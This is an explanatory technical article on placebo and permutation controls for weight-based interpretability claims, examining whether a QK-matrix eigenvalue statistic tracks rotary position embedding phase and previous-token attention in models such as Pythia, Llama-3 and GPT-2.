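# Placebo and permutation controls in weight-based interpretability

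## What does it mean to read a mechanism from a model's weights?

Weight-based interpretability studies how a neural network works by examining its trained parameters, without running the network on text. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the detailed computations inside a network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to a programmer reverse engineering compiled software. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models, and in particular its attention heads, which move information from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

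In a typical weight-based study, an analyst computes a statistic from each attention head's weight matrices, finds that it correlates with something the head does, and infers that the statistic reveals how the head does it. This inference is weak because trained matrices have many properties that vary together, so a statistic that appears to reflect one architectural feature may only reflect something general about the weights. Two controls address this error. A placebo control runs the same analysis on a model that lacks the feature. A permutation control randomly reorders the weights that carry the feature and repeats the calculation. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) applied both controls to a claim about rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method by which many recent language models represent word order.

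### An attention head as a single matrix

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers, x, which successive layers update. An attention head multiplies that vector by a matrix of query weights, W_Q, to produce a query, and by a matrix of key weights, W_K, to produce a key. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is the score of the pair. A softmax function then converts token i's scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the head passes information to token i from each token in those proportions. GPT-style language models mask out later tokens, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

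Queries and keys enter the score only through their product, so the two matrices reduce to one:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ M x_j, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

M is the static QK matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another before any rotation. Elhage and colleagues separated this part of a head, which determines where the head attends, from the output and value weights, which determine what it passes on.

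Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while x has hundreds or thousands. Let q_a be the weights that produce dimension a of the query, and k_a the weights that produce dimension a of the key. Common software stores each of these as a column of a matrix. M is the sum of q_a k_aᵀ over all the dimensions of the head. In a model without rotations, the individual columns have no meaning of their own, because an analyst can mix the query columns with any invertible matrix and apply the compensating matrix to the key columns without changing M or any score. RoPE removes most of this freedom because it assigns each column to a particular plane and frequency.

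M need not be symmetric, so the score between two tokens can change when they swap roles as query and key. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, whose contribution to the score changes sign when the tokens swap. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) used this split to compare training objectives in *The underlying structures of self-attention*. They found that models trained to fill in missing words from both sides have more symmetric QK matrices than models trained to predict the next word, across families that included BERT, GPT, Llama-3 and Mistral. Li then applied the same split to the functions of individual heads.

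### Three ways of supplying position

M contains no information about word order, so it gives two given vectors the same score whether their tokens are adjacent or a thousand words apart. A transformer therefore needs another source of positional information. Li compared seven models that obtain it in three ways.

GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B are learned-absolute models, which add to each token embedding the trained vector for its position at the start of the network. The head's input x therefore contains both position and token content, and a head can attend to the preceding token if M gives a high score to pairs of vectors from neighbouring positions.

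BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens. ALiBi applies this penalty after the dot product, so the query and key weights do not have to represent position.

The remaining three models, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, use RoPE. It rotates the query and the key, each by an angle proportional to its token's position, before the head takes their dot product, and adds nothing to the embedding or the score. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers*, describe this as a multiplicative coupling of content and position. M therefore gives the whole score in GPT-2 (apart from small bias terms), but in a RoPE model it gives only the score that two tokens would have at distance zero.

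### One rotary plane, step by step

RoPE divides a head's dimensions into pairs, and each pair spans a plane with its own frequency. Take the plane of columns a and b, with a frequency of θ radians per token. Let the query of the token at position i have coordinates (u_a, u_b) in this plane, and the key of the token at position j have coordinates (v_a, v_b). RoPE turns the query through the angle iθ and the key through jθ. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends only on the difference between their angles, so the absolute positions drop out and only the distance Δ = j − i remains. The previous token has Δ = −1. Multiplying out the rotation gives the plane's contribution to the score:

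cos(Δθ) × (u_a v_a + u_b v_b) + sin(Δθ) × (u_b v_a − u_a v_b)

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the full RoPE score in this form, as a cosine term plus a sine term for every plane. Since u_a is q_aᵀx_i and v_a is k_aᵀx_j, each bracket corresponds to a matrix built from the weights alone:

Re(M_t) = q_a k_aᵀ + q_b k_bᵀ

Im(M_t) = q_b k_aᵀ − q_a k_bᵀ

Here t numbers the planes. The names "real" and "imaginary" come from treating each pair of columns as one complex column, q_a + i q_b, where i is the imaginary unit. The interaction M_t is then the complex query column times the conjugate of the complex key column.

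Within each plane, only Im(M_t) distinguishes backward from forward, because its term is multiplied by sin(Δθ), which changes sign with Δ, while the real term is multiplied by cos(Δθ), which does not. For the same two token vectors, the score at distance Δ minus the score at −Δ is therefore 2 sin(Δθ) times the imaginary term, summed over planes. A causally masked language model never scores a later token, but the asymmetry is still useful because it lets the score within a plane peak one token back instead of being symmetric around the current token.

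At Δ = 0 the sine is zero and the cosine is one, so the static matrix M includes all of Re(M_t) and none of Im(M_t). In Llama-3, where RoPE rotates every column, M is the sum of the Re(M_t). In Pythia, M is that sum plus the contribution of the columns that RoPE does not rotate.

For example, suppose that θ is 1 and that every token has the key (1, 0) and the query (0.54, −0.84), which is the key turned back by one radian. The cosine bracket is then 0.54 and the sine bracket −0.84. The previous token scores 0.29 + 0.71 = 1.00, the current token 0.54, and a token one step ahead would score 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, used this construction to prove that RoPE permits sharply positional heads, and they found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that appear to come close to it. Urrutia, Sanchez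 Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, observed a similar arrangement of queries and keys in a small transformer trained on a counting-back task. However, the score from a single plane repeats about every six tokens, and the token seven places back scores 0.96 in the example, so singling out the previous token requires large weights or several frequencies.

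With the usual base of 10,000, the frequencies run from one radian per token in the fastest plane to roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian in the slowest. Which columns share a plane is a matter of convention. Some descriptions pair neighbours, the first column with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Li's models follow the rotate-half convention, which NVIDIA's documentation page *RoPE (Rotary Position Embedding)* calls "halved" rotation. It pairs each column in the first half with the column at the same position in the second half. The pairing is this assignment of columns to planes, each with its frequency.

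The columns that RoPE rotates form the rotary block. In Llama-3 the block covers the whole head, so the 128-dimensional heads of Llama-3-8B have 64 rotating planes. In Pythia it covers 25% of the head, which gives 16 planes in the 128-dimensional heads of Pythia-1.4B and eight in the 64-dimensional heads of Pythia-410m. The eight planes in Pythia-410m use 16 columns, with column 1 paired with column 9, and each plane rotates at about a third of the speed of the one before. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes partial RoPE like Pythia's as ordinary RoPE with the frequency set to zero in some planes.

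### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is. Other heads can depend on it. For example, an induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. To do this, it needs each token to hold information about the token before it, which a previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies. Removing a previous-token head can therefore damage a capability that relies on heads in later layers.

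Previous-token heads also make a convenient test case for claims about position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines a head as positional on a given input if its scores stay the same when the tokens at earlier positions are shuffled, and as symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. An ideal previous-token head is positional by this definition. Barbero and colleagues found that positional heads in Gemma 7B rely on the highest RoPE frequencies. Urrutia and colleagues, who studied Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models, instead link positional behaviour to moderately high frequencies and associate the highest ones with nearly uniform attention. Both studies find that a head's behaviour is related to the frequencies it uses, so it is reasonable to look for a trace of that behaviour in the weights.

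### The statistics

Li tried to read previous-token behaviour from M with a statistic called D_head, computed from M's eigenvalues. These are the factors by which M scales certain directions. If an eigenvalue is real, M stretches, shrinks or flips vectors along its direction. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which M also rotates vectors.

D_head = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

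The sums run over all eigenvalues λ of M. A value of 0 means that M only stretches, and a value of 1 means that its eigenvalues are purely rotational. This rotation is a property of the matrix M, distinct from the rotation that RoPE applies to queries and keys.

The simpler rival is the antisymmetric fraction, which Li labels dir_frac:

antisymmetric fraction = ‖(M − Mᵀ)/2‖ / ‖M‖

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The fraction is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for a wholly antisymmetric one. It carries the same information as the symmetry score of Saponati and colleagues. Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2 compared with the version in Li's preprint, but this doesn't change how heads rank. The antisymmetric fraction and D_head usually rise and fall together, but not always. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 2) has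 an antisymmetric fraction of 0.62, but its D_head is 0 because its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both real.

A random matrix of the same kind has an antisymmetric fraction of about 0.71 and a D_head of about 0.61, so high values of either statistic should be compared with these baselines rather than with zero. In the RoPE models, Li found that the strong previous-token heads were close to the random value of D_head, while the median head had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A "rotational" head in this literature has therefore kept something like the structure of an untrained matrix, while most other heads have lost it.

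A third quantity, the imaginary share, describes the RoPE planes directly. It is the fraction of a head's rotary weight that makes its score differ between looking back and looking forward. Li calls it rope_imag_frac, and the preprint writes out a formula only for the version that serves as a penalty in its training experiments:

imaginary share = Σ_t ‖Im(M_t)‖² / Σ_t (‖Re(M_t)‖² + ‖Im(M_t)‖²)

In the worked example above, the imaginary share equals 0.71. Li reports 0.500 for Pythia heads before training, as this formula predicts for random weights. A formula with unsquared norms would predict the same value, so the exact definition behind the trained-model figures remains a little uncertain. The range in practice is narrow, with the main previous-token head of Pythia-410m ending training at only 0.578. Even so, the imaginary share correlates with previous-token behaviour across heads, at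 +0.53 in Pythia-410m, +0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and +0.50 in Llama-3-8B.

These are Spearman correlations, which compare the ranks of heads on two measures and run from −1 to +1. A partial correlation measures the association that remains after controlling for a third variable. Li's default procedure fits one straight line to predict D_head from the antisymmetric fraction and another to predict the previous-token score from the same fraction, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals. A positive result means that, among heads with similar antisymmetric fractions, those with a higher D_head tend to attend more to the previous token. Attenuation is the percentage by which adding more control variables shrinks such an association. If a partial correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the attenuation is 75%.

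### The claim and the first evidence for it

Li claims that, in RoPE models, D_head predicts previous-token behaviour beyond what the antisymmetric fraction predicts, because it tracks the RoPE phase, meaning the Im(M_t) of the rotary planes. If this is right, an analyst could flag the heads that handle position without running the model, which Li proposes as a practical use.

The algebra does not guarantee a link between D_head and the phase, because D_head depends only on M, and M does not contain Im(M_t). In the worked example, every token has the same query and the same key, so both parts of the plane are multiples of one symmetric matrix. M then has no complex eigenvalues and D_head is zero, but the head still attends to the previous token through Im(M_t). Any link in real models is therefore an empirical regularity of trained weights.

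To test the connection, Li added the imaginary share and a frequency centroid, two summaries of the RoPE phase, to the controls. The centroid locates the directional weight on the scale from fast planes to slow ones. If D_head predicts behaviour only because it tracks the phase, it should add little predictive power once the controls include these summaries.

| Model | Columns rotated | Partial correlation | With phase controls | Attenuation, default estimator | Attenuation, fully rank-based |
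|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 25% | +0.35 | +0.14 | 61% | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25% | +0.50 | +0.31 | 38% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | +0.33 | +0.006 | about 98% | 70% |

Under Li's default estimator, the table supports the claim, most strongly in Llama-3, where nearly the whole association disappears. The fully rank-based estimates in the last column support it less, with attenuation lower in all three models by 14 to 28 percentage points. Li's default fits straight lines to the raw values and ranks only the residuals. A fully rank-based estimator uses ranks throughout, which makes it less sensitive to curved relationships and to extreme heads. That sensitivity matters for previous-token scores because most heads score near zero and a handful score very high. Neither estimator is definitively correct, but the choice changes the results. With the rank-based estimator, the remaining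 association in Llama-3 is +0.075, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, and the attenuation in Pythia-1.4B nearly vanishes. Li's list of contributions gives a range of 47–61% for models with 25% RoPE, which covers Pythia-410m under the two estimators but omits Pythia-1.4B.

The control that reduces the correlation also differs between models. In Pythia-410m, controlling for the frequency centroid alone leaves a partial correlation of +0.35, and the attenuation comes from controlling for the imaginary share. In Llama-3, controlling for the imaginary share alone leaves +0.32, while controlling for the frequency centroid alone brings the correlation down to zero. Li suggests this is because all directional content is rotary when RoPE rotates every column, so heads differ more in where they put that content on the frequency scale than in how much they have. The explanation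 is plausible, but it came after the result, and a claim that either of two variables can satisfy is easier to satisfy than a claim about one.

### Why attenuation alone proves little

D_head, the antisymmetric fraction, the imaginary share and the frequency centroid are all deterministic functions of the same query and key weights. Some overlap between them is only to be expected. For any single plane, the definitions above imply

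‖Re(M_t)‖² + ‖Im(M_t)‖² = (‖q_a‖² + ‖q_b‖²) × (‖k_a‖² + ‖k_b‖²)

so that, for columns of given lengths, a larger imaginary part means a smaller real part. The real parts are what RoPE contributes to M, and in Llama-3 they are all that M contains. It would be surprising if a statistic computed from M showed no relationship with the imaginary share, and a relationship of this kind needs no help from anything the phase does when the model runs. Li is explicit on this point, and describes the attenuation as an accounting of shared variance and not as causal mediation.

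Attenuation occurs whenever a control variable correlates with both the predictor and the outcome, whatever the reason. In Pythia, for instance, heads may differ in how they use the 16 or 32 rotary columns as a group. A summary computed from those columns could reflect that difference and weaken D_head's association with previous-token behaviour, even if the assignment of columns to planes and frequencies were irrelevant. Low attenuation is also ambiguous, because a crude summary of a real mechanism will account for only part of its effect.

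The association that the controls weaken also appears in some models without RoPE. In OPT-1.3B, the partial correlation between D_head and previous-token behaviour is +0.35, the same as in Pythia-410m, which uses RoPE. It is +0.34 in BLOOM-1b1 and +0.20 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, while GPT-2 has −0.21 with a confidence interval that includes zero. Li traces much of the positive association to small differences among the many heads that barely attend to the previous token, and warns against treating these aggregate figures as a sign of the architecture.

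A figure such as 61% therefore needs to be compared with the attenuation that the same procedure would produce if the RoPE phase played no role. A null control provides this comparison by repeating the analysis under conditions that remove the proposed mechanism. Li's two controls support somewhat different conclusions. The fake pairing yields no previous-token signal in learned-absolute models, but randomly reordering the rotary columns in Pythia still produces a good part of the attenuation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null condition were true.

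## What does a fake pairing show on a model without rotary positions?

A placebo test repeats an analysis in a setting where the supposed cause is absent. If the signal still appears, something else must be producing it. Laboratory scientists call this a negative control. For example, they run a sample without the target substance through the same assay. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, presented the method as a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies, where researchers do not assign the exposure. Epidemiologists still use their framework. A later guidance paper, *Negative controls and how to use them*, adopts it and recommends that researchers state the suspected source of bias and its expected direction in advance.

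Social scientists usually call this method a placebo test. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023) classify such tests by whether they change the outcome, the treatment or the population. One example is a study of how Russian television news affected Ukrainian voters in 2014. Places with a better signal voted more for pro-Russian parties, but those places might already have leaned that way. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis among Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the signal, and found no association. Li's control also changes the population, using heads from three models that never rotate a query or key.

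A placebo can also expose a false result. Achen and Bartels linked the 1916 shark attacks in New Jersey to a fall in support for Woodrow Wilson in beach counties, with a p-value of 0.01. Fowler and Hall then compared coastal and inland counties in the same way in 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks, as Eggers and colleagues describe. They found a significant difference in 27% of these combinations, whereas a sound test would find one in about 5%.

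Two conditions make such a test informative. The cause must have no effect in the placebo setting, and any flaw in the main analysis must be present there too. For the second reason, Eggers and colleagues recommend changing as little as possible between the two analyses. They also use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change one's mind. Let p₀ be the probability that the placebo shows a signal when the main analysis is sound, and p₁ the probability that it shows one when the main analysis has the suspected flaw. If no signal appears, the odds that the analysis is sound increase by this factor:

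(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

With p₀ at 5%, the odds rise almost fivefold if p₁ is 80%, but by only 6% if p₁ is 10%, in which case the researcher learns almost nothing from the test. A clean placebo result is therefore stronger evidence when the test is more likely to detect a problem. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* adds that a near-zero result can also come from two biases that cancel out.

### Li's placebo, step by step

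GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B have no rotary planes, so Li imposed some for the analysis without changing the models. The fake pairing follows the rotate-half convention and covers every column of the head. In GPT-2's 64-dimensional heads, it pairs column 1 with column 33, column 2 with column 34, and so on, which gives 32 planes. OPT-1.3B's heads are the same size, and GPT-Neo-1.3B's 128-dimensional heads give 64 planes.

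For each fake plane, Li computed the real and imaginary parts as if RoPE rotated its two columns. This gave every head a fake imaginary share, which Li correlated with the head's previous-token score. Li then added the fake phase features to the controls in the partial correlation between D_head and previous-token behaviour, and measured how much the correlation weakened.

| Model | Heads | Fake imaginary share and previous-token score | Partial correlation of D_head, before fake controls | 95% interval of the partial correlation |
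|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.51 to +0.08 |
| OPT-1.3B | 768 | −0.06 | +0.35 | +0.19 to +0.48 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 384 | −0.09 | +0.20 | +0.07 to +0.33 |

None of the three correlations with the fake share is statistically significant, whereas the imaginary share from the real pairing correlates at +0.42 to +0.53 in the RoPE models. The fake features weaken the association of D_head by 4% to 22%, but Li does not break this range down by model. Li concludes that the recipe finds nothing in models without RoPE.

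The result rules out one simple explanation, that pairing columns and dividing one norm by another produces a number that tracks previous-token behaviour in any transformer. The number did not track that behaviour in these three.

### How strong is the evidence?

A nonsignificant correlation is weak evidence of no association here, especially in GPT-2. Heads in the same layer resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of heads. Li reports that this similarity shrinks the sample by a factor, called the design effect, of 3.6 to 6.9. If that range applies to GPT-2, its 144 heads are equivalent to about 21 to 40 independent ones. A correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level with 40 independent heads, and about 0.43 with 21, so the test could easily have missed a moderate association.

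Finding a significant result in one group and not in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. The estimates and their uncertainty have to be compared directly. Li gives no intervals for the placebo correlations, but the design effects allow a rough calculation. With the largest design effect and the standard approximation for a correlation, the 95% intervals are about −0.54 to +0.31 for GPT-2, −0.24 to +0.13 for OPT-1.3B and −0.35 to +0.18 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. On the same assumptions, the lowest correlation among the RoPE models, +0.42 in Pythia-1.4B, has an interval of about +0.18 to +0.62.

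All three placebo intervals exclude +0.42, and each placebo estimate is more than two standard errors of the difference below the Pythia-1.4B figure. On this measure, the evidence for a difference from RoPE models is therefore stronger than the phrase "not significant" implies. There is less evidence that the correlation is zero than the phrase suggests, because the GPT-2 interval also includes fairly strong negative correlations.

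The attenuation figures are harder to interpret because a percentage depends on the size of the original association. In GPT-2, an attenuation of 22% would move the partial correlation by only 0.05, within an interval 0.59 wide, so the percentage means very little. GPT-Neo-1.3B has only a small positive association.

OPT-1.3B is the informative case because its partial correlation of +0.35 matches Pythia-410m's, so the controls have the same amount to reduce in both models. Even if OPT-1.3B had the largest reduction in Li's range, the fake controls would lower its correlation only to 0.27, while the real phase controls lower Pythia-410m's to 0.14. BLOOM-1b1 has a similar association and no RoPE, so it could have provided a second comparison, but Li ran the placebo only on the models with learned absolute positions.

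The comparison is less favourable for Pythia-1.4B, whose 10% attenuation under the fully rank-based estimator falls inside the placebo range. Li does not say which estimator produced the placebo figures. It was probably the default, in which case a fair comparison for the rank-based results would need placebos computed with the rank-based estimator.

The two placebo results are also not independent. In the simplest case, with a single control, adjusting for it removes at most the product of its correlations with the predictor and the outcome. The fake imaginary share is nearly uncorrelated with previous-token behaviour, so adjusting for it can't reduce the association much, and the low attenuation percentages partly repeat the first finding.

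One could also correct the main estimate by subtracting the placebo estimate. Eggers and colleagues note that this would remove the bias if it were equal in both populations. Under the default estimator, at least 39 percentage points of attenuation would then remain in Pythia-410m and at least 16 in Pythia-1.4B. Equal bias is a strong assumption for models that differ in training data and architecture. The blog post *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to make this kind of correction with Bayesian multilevel models that carry the uncertainty through. Three placebo models would give such a method little data.

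The fake pairing in GPT-2 also uses all of a head's columns, whereas Pythia rotates only a quarter of them. Differences in how heads use that quarter as a group are a block-level confound, which cannot arise in GPT-2 because it has no such group. The placebo would therefore show no effect even if the confound produced the whole result in Pythia, so it fails the second condition for an informative test.

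Llama-3 rotates every column, so the coverage matches there. However, its attenuation comes almost entirely from the frequency centroid, and Li reports no placebo correlation for a fake centroid. The fake centroid can have contributed only to the combined attenuation figures.

Researchers who run placebo tests on their own claims also have an incentive to report null results, as Dreber, Johannesson and Yang point out. Eggers and colleagues recommend preregistration as a remedy. Li preregistered questions about training dynamics and predictions for constrained training, but does not list the placebo among them. There is no particular sign of selective reporting, since Li reports the correlations for all three learned-absolute models and uses the same recipe as for RoPE models. The main degree of freedom is the choice to pair all columns rather than a quarter of them.

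### Why the placebo is easy to pass

A more basic problem is that the columns of a GPT-2 head have no fixed meaning, because an analyst can mix them without changing any score. The fake pairing therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of columns training happened to produce.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives how much of this freedom remains under RoPE, where the score has to stay the same at every distance. The only changes allowed within each plane are turning the query and key columns through the same angle, and multiplying both query columns by a positive number while dividing both key columns by it. A 64-dimensional head therefore has two free parameters per plane, or 64 in total, when RoPE rotates every column, compared with 64 × 64 = 4,096 without RoPE.

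The difference matters because the permitted changes in GPT-2 can alter the imaginary share, while those in a RoPE model cannot. For example, a head with two columns, where q_a and k_a are both (1, 0) and q_b and k_b are both (0, 1), has a fake imaginary share of 0.50. Multiplying q_b by three and dividing k_b by three leaves M unchanged, so every score in a learned-absolute model stays the same, but the fake imaginary share rises to 0.82. Over all of training, the genuine imaginary share of Pythia-410m's main previous-token head changed by far less.

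In a RoPE model, the same edit would change Im(M_t) and therefore the scores between tokens at different positions. The two versions of the head can have different training losses, so the trained columns reflect something about what the head does.

Trained columns in GPT-2 are unlikely to be as lopsided as the edited ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, discourages a split such as 3 and 1/3. But it does not discourage applying the same rotation to all 64 query and key columns, because this preserves both the scores and the overall size of the weights. That rotation can move weight between the real and imaginary parts of the fake planes.

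Li recognises this freedom elsewhere in the preprint, describing the raw entries of the query and key matrices as artefacts of it and checking that a random mixing leaves D_head unchanged to about 14 decimal places. The fake imaginary share would fail that check because it is not a function of M. One would expect a quantity that depends so heavily on an arbitrary choice of coordinates to correlate only weakly with behaviour, whether or not the RoPE analysis is confounded. In the Bayes' rule notation above, p₁ may therefore be only slightly larger than p₀.

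The placebo is not completely empty, though. For any plane, the definitions of the two parts imply

‖Re(M_t)‖² − ‖Im(M_t)‖² = (‖q_a‖² − ‖q_b‖²)(‖k_a‖² − ‖k_b‖²) + 4(q_a · q_b)(k_a · k_b)

If a head's key columns have the same lengths and pairwise dot products as its query columns, both terms on the right are squares or multiples of squares, so the real part is at least as large as the imaginary part in every fake plane. A common rotation of the columns doesn't change this. The gap tends to be larger in heads that concentrate their weight in a few dimensions. If previous-token heads differed from other heads in this way, the fake imaginary share could have shown the difference even without RoPE. The placebo is therefore some evidence against this type of confound, but much weaker evidence against confounds that depend on particular columns.

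The same difficulty affects other statistics designed for RoPE. Bento defines a quantity ρ that measures how much the rotations change a head's query-key matrix, relative to the size of M, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. ρ stays constant under all the changes that RoPE permits, and it correlates with induction scores at −0.55 to −0.74 in four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 has no rotations, so ρ would be zero for every head. A placebo would again have to impose fake rotations on columns that an analyst could equally well have mixed in another way.

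### How GPT-2 attends to nearby tokens without RoPE

A placebo model must lack the mechanism thought to carry the effect, here the rotary pairing, but it should still show the behaviour. If none of its heads attended to the previous token, a fake imaginary share would have nothing to correlate with, and the test could not fail. GPT-2 meets the second requirement because it has previous-token heads, the clearest of which Li labels 4.11 (layer 4, head 11).

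GPT-2 gets its positional information from 1,024 trained 768-dimensional vectors, one for each position. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variation among them in the smallest GPT-2 model. Plotted in those dimensions, the vectors form a helix, apart from outliers at the first and last positions. Of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined, all but gpt2-xl show a clear helix.

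This shape resembles what RoPE does by design. Moving one token along a regular helix involves the same rotation and shift from any starting position. A fixed matrix could therefore turn each position's vector towards its predecessor's, at least approximately, and M could include such a matrix.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out how position enters the scores in the first layer of GPT-2. The input to that layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p, divided by a normalising factor σ. Substituting this sum into the score gives six terms:

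score(i, j) = (e_iᵀ M e_j + p_iᵀ M p_j + e_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M e_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀ e_j + bᵀ p_j) / σ_j

Here M includes the fixed part of the normalisation, and b combines the head's key weights with its query bias, a constant vector added to every query. The formula omits terms that are the same for every j because softmax cancels them.

Two of the six terms depend on position alone. In the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues plot, bᵀp_j rises almost steadily with j. Since GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, this term is highest for the token itself and those just before it. The other term, p_iᵀMp_j, rises and falls in waves but is also high for nearby positions. After softmax, their sum concentrates attention on nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

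Kamoda and colleagues checked this account against attention weights measured on web text. At position 500, head 7 of the first layer behaved much as the two terms predict. Head 1 did not. It attended mostly to the current token because its token-to-token term e_iᵀMe_j spans a much wider range than its positional terms. *Positional kernels of attention heads* also lists head 7 as having a local pattern, and describes other first-layer heads whose attention decays slowly or is almost uniform. These patterns keep roughly the same shape from one position to the next, so GPT-2 has learned a form of relative position from absolute position vectors.

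The analysis covers only the first layer, and heads in later layers can use positional information that earlier heads have written into the token vectors. The steadily rising term comes from the query bias, which, as Li also notes, is not part of M. Statistics computed from M, including D_head, the antisymmetric fraction and the fake imaginary share, therefore omit part of what makes first-layer heads in GPT-2 favour nearby tokens. Llama-3 has no such bias terms.

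GPT-2 is a proper placebo for the claim that the imaginary share reflects RoPE, because it rotates no columns. It is a poor placebo for the broader idea that D_head detects positional rotation in M, since M could contain a learned rotation that acts on the helix. A positive result could therefore have come from a confound or from a real mechanism other than RoPE. Only 22% of GPT-2's heads have a lower D_head than head 4.11, which suggests that this head's weights do not rely on such a rotation.

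The learned-absolute models cannot show whether it matters which columns are assigned to which planes, because they have no real assignment to compare with a fake one. Testing this requires a RoPE model, where an analyst can scramble the pairing while leaving M intact.

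## What does shuffling the rotary columns preserve, and what does it destroy?

For the permutation control, Li shuffled the rotary columns of Pythia's query and key matrices, using the same random order for both, and computed the phase features as if the shuffled order were the model's own. In Pythia-410m, columns 1 and 9 normally form the fastest plane. If a shuffle moves column 12 to position 1 and column 3 to position 9, the analysis treats those two as the fastest plane.

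The scrambled weights never go back into the model, so the previous-token scores come from the intact model and are the same in every repetition. If the phase features weaken the association of D_head because they describe the model's actual planes, scrambled features should weaken it much less. If they weaken it equally, the choice of planes explains none of the weakening.

### Why M stays the same

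M is the sum of q_a k_aᵀ over the columns of the head. A shuffle moves each query column together with its key column, so it only changes the order of the terms in that sum. M keeps its eigenvalues and its antisymmetric part, so neither D_head nor the antisymmetric fraction changes.

The shuffle is a special case of the compensated column mixing that leaves M unchanged. In that mixing, the matrix applied to the keys is the inverse transpose of the one applied to the queries. A permutation matrix is its own inverse transpose, so queries and keys need the same reordering.

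This invariance also avoids a problem with the placebo, which compares models that start from different partial correlations. In Pythia-410m, the partial correlation starts at +0.35 in every shuffle, so any difference in attenuation comes from the scrambled features.

### A head with four columns

A small invented head shows how much can change while M stays fixed. Let e₁ and e₂ be unit vectors along two axes of the token vector, and give the head four rotary columns:

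| Column | Query weights | Key weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ | e₁ |
| 2 | e₂ | e₂ |
| 3 | e₁ | −e₁/2 |
| 4 | e₂ | −e₂/2 |

Adding the four products gives M = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ − e₁e₁ᵀ/2 − e₂e₂ᵀ/2, which is half the identity matrix. It is symmetric with real eigenvalues, so the antisymmetric fraction and D_head are both zero.

The rotate-half convention pairs column 1 with column 3 and column 2 with column 4. For the first plane, the definitions give

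Re(M₁) = q₁k₁ᵀ + q₃k₃ᵀ = e₁e₁ᵀ − e₁e₁ᵀ/2 = e₁e₁ᵀ/2

Im(M₁) = q₃k₁ᵀ − q₁k₃ᵀ = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₁e₁ᵀ/2 = 3e₁e₁ᵀ/2

The squared norms are 0.25 and 2.25, and the second plane has the same values. Four columns allow only two other pairings:

| Pairing | Total squared norm of real parts | Total squared norm of imaginary parts | Imaginary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) and (2,4), the true one | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
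| (1,2) and (3,4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,4) and (2,3) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The real parts sum to half the identity in every row of the table, but the imaginary parts need not have a fixed sum. The formula for the score of one plane in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows why. The coefficient of the cosine multiplies each query coordinate by the same coordinate of the key, while the coefficient of the sine multiplies it by the partner coordinate of the key. Pairing the coordinates differently therefore keeps the products in the cosine terms but replaces those in the sine terms.

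Running the model with the scrambled columns would change its attention scores. Suppose the first plane turns by one radian per token and the second by 0.01, and two tokens both have the vector e₁. Under the true pairing, the score is 0.5 at distance zero, −0.99 when the key is one token back and 1.53 when it is one token ahead. Under the pairing (1,2) and (3,4), the score is still 0.5 at distance zero, but it is 0.04 one token away in either direction. Exchanging columns 1 and 3 within their plane would reverse the original preference, so the previous token would score 1.53, but the imaginary share would remain 0.9. The share therefore measures how much of a head's weight distinguishes the two directions, but not which direction the head prefers.

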